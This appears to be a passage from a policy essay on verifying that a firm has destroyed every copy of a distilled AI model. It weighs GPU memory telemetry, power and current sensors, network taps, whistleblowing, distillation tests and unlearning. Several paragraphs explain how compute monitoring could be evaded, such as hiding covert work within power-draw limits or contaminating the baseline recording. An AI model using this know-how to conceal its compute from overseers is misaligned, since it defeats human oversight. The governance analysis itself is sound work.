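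Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They put random data in a chip's memory and, at unpredictable times, send the chip puzzles that require the data. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection and answers late. They describe this as an indicator of use, not proof.

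In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, which could include a program that erases memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's Confidential Computing, describes how a dedicated processor on the chip overwrites memory using signed commands. It also finds that the completion signals sent to the driver are unprotected, so an inspector should not accept such a signal as evidence of deletion. Nvidia also excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats the feature is meant to resist, and State B could attempt such attacks because the chips would be in its own buildings.

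### Looking for copies that nobody declared

Counting storage devices is impractical because every office and household has some. AI chips are easier to count because few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. But Dell lists K3, a model nearly three times the size of S, as compatible with its XE9780, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. An inventory that missed one such server could miss a working copy of K3.

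Monitoring large clusters detects some uses of S better than others. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a sensor clamped to a chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip ran the work its operator had declared, and software then flagged anything different. The software caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. If State B's firm secretly resumed training S on a monitored chip, this method would probably detect it. But the experiment used only one small model, so it does not show whether the method can distinguish S answering questions from a permitted model doing the same.

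The first recording is also a weak point. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The software then missed all of one type of hidden training and raised no alarm on the declared work. Inspectors should therefore control what runs during the first recording.

Total power consumption is much less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an operator could run while the power reading remained consistent with the declared work. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity (more than 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format). Under the tightest restrictions considered, which include rerunning the declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to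 590 chips, enough to run more than 70 copies of S on eight chips each.

Network taps could show whether S enters or leaves a monitored building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash everything passing through a data centre's cables, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Taps installed after the judgment cannot reveal what the firm sent out before it.

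Whistleblowers can report events that no sensor recorded. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send staff to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had talked. One person can hide a drive, but using S in a product takes many more people, so a reward for information is more likely to expose a hidden copy that is in use than one that is only stored.

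### Testing the firm's later models

If the firm fine-tunes a hidden copy of S and releases the result under a new name, comparing its weights with those of S should reveal this. In the copied-weights variant, the new model also descends from T, so State A can compare it with T directly and does not need S.

If the firm trains a new model from scratch on S's answers, that model is much harder to detect. It inherits no weights, and the test for distillation requires knowing the questions used to produce the training data. This time the firm asked S those questions on its own machines, so T's developer has no logs of them. The test would also require a copy of S for comparison, so deleting every copy would remove the means of enforcing the order. A neutral body should therefore keep the sealed copy, with its divided key, until monitoring ends.

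Because repeated tests add to the risk of a false accusation, inspectors should set the false-positive rate for each test below 2%. At 0.1%, testing 12 innocent models would carry about a 1% chance of accusing at least one of them. No test will detect S if the firm stores it without using it, or uses it only inside a secret project. If the firm uses S just to choose which training examples to keep, the traces may be too faint to find.

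### Removing part of a model

A firm that distilled T into S may offer to keep S but make it "unlearn" what it gained from T. Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. It is a doubtful remedy here because T probably improved S's general reasoning, and nobody could list exactly what to remove.

Unlearning has also often proved reversible. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that after several methods had apparently removed a set of facts from a model, retraining it on some of those facts restored 88% of its original accuracy on the others. Another team found that year that compressing the weights of unlearned models to four bits raised the share of supposedly removed knowledge they retained from 21% to 83%. In results published in 2025, training a new model on the answers of an unlearned one left much less to recover, but this takes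 a large part of the compute needed for a new training run.

Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with and without a particular piece of data can produce the same weights. An examiner therefore cannot establish from the weights alone that a developer has removed the data's influence, and has to check the procedure. If the developer rebuilds S from a version saved before it used T, the examiner can rerun parts of that training. If the developer kept no such version, deletion is easier to verify than unlearning.

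### What disarmament inspectors could count

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it. They could weigh the containers, sample the contents and watch the destruction plants around the clock. This worked well for declared stocks, but after Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, inspectors spent the next decade questioning whether it had declared everything.

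South Africa is a closer parallel because it dismantled its six nuclear weapons before any inspector arrived. When the government disclosed the programme in 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency had to work out whether any weapons material was missing. It used years of operating records to compare the uranium fed into the enrichment plant with the product and waste that came out. The agency found a discrepancy at first, but after further investigation it concluded that the totals were consistent.

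No such calculation is possible for weights, because copying them uses up no measurable material. In this respect they resemble the weapons programme's technical documents. South Africa destroyed most of those too, but nobody could prove that no photocopy survived. This uncertainty mattered less because a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium, which is scarce and measurable. The equivalent for S is computing power, but running a model takes so little that controlling chips can prevent only large-scale use.

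### A realistic order for Model S

The tribunal should order the firm to declare every copy of S, including backups, compressed versions and checkpoints saved during training. Inspectors would compare the declaration with the firm's storage logs. Monitoring could then last two years, by which time S will probably have lost most of its commercial value. The confidence levels below are rough judgments.

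| What inspectors verify | How and for how long | Confidence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has destroyed the declared copies | Shredding or erasure within two weeks | Very high |
| The firm's public service does not use S | Comparison of answers, monthly for two years | High |
| The firm is not training S further on known large clusters | Current sensors and network taps for two years | Moderate until somebody has tested them at scale |
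| Later models do not reuse S's weights | A test before each release for two years | Very high for the models tested |
| Later models have not learned from S's answers | The same | Low to moderate |
| No hidden copy exists | Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | Low |

Confidence that the firm kept no copy will not grow much with time. Suppose State A initially sees a 30% chance that the firm kept one, and two years of checks would expose it half the time. If the checks find nothing, the chance is still 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. The final certificate should therefore state that the firm destroyed the copies it declared and that inspectors found no sign of others. The order should also make keeping a copy a new breach with a penalty fixed in advance, so that the firm still faces consequences if a copy is discovered in the third year.

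If the firm has already published S, as Moonshot did with K3, most of this effort would be wasted. Inspectors should then check only that the firm and the large hosting companies in State B have stopped offering S. An ordinary customer account is enough for this check.
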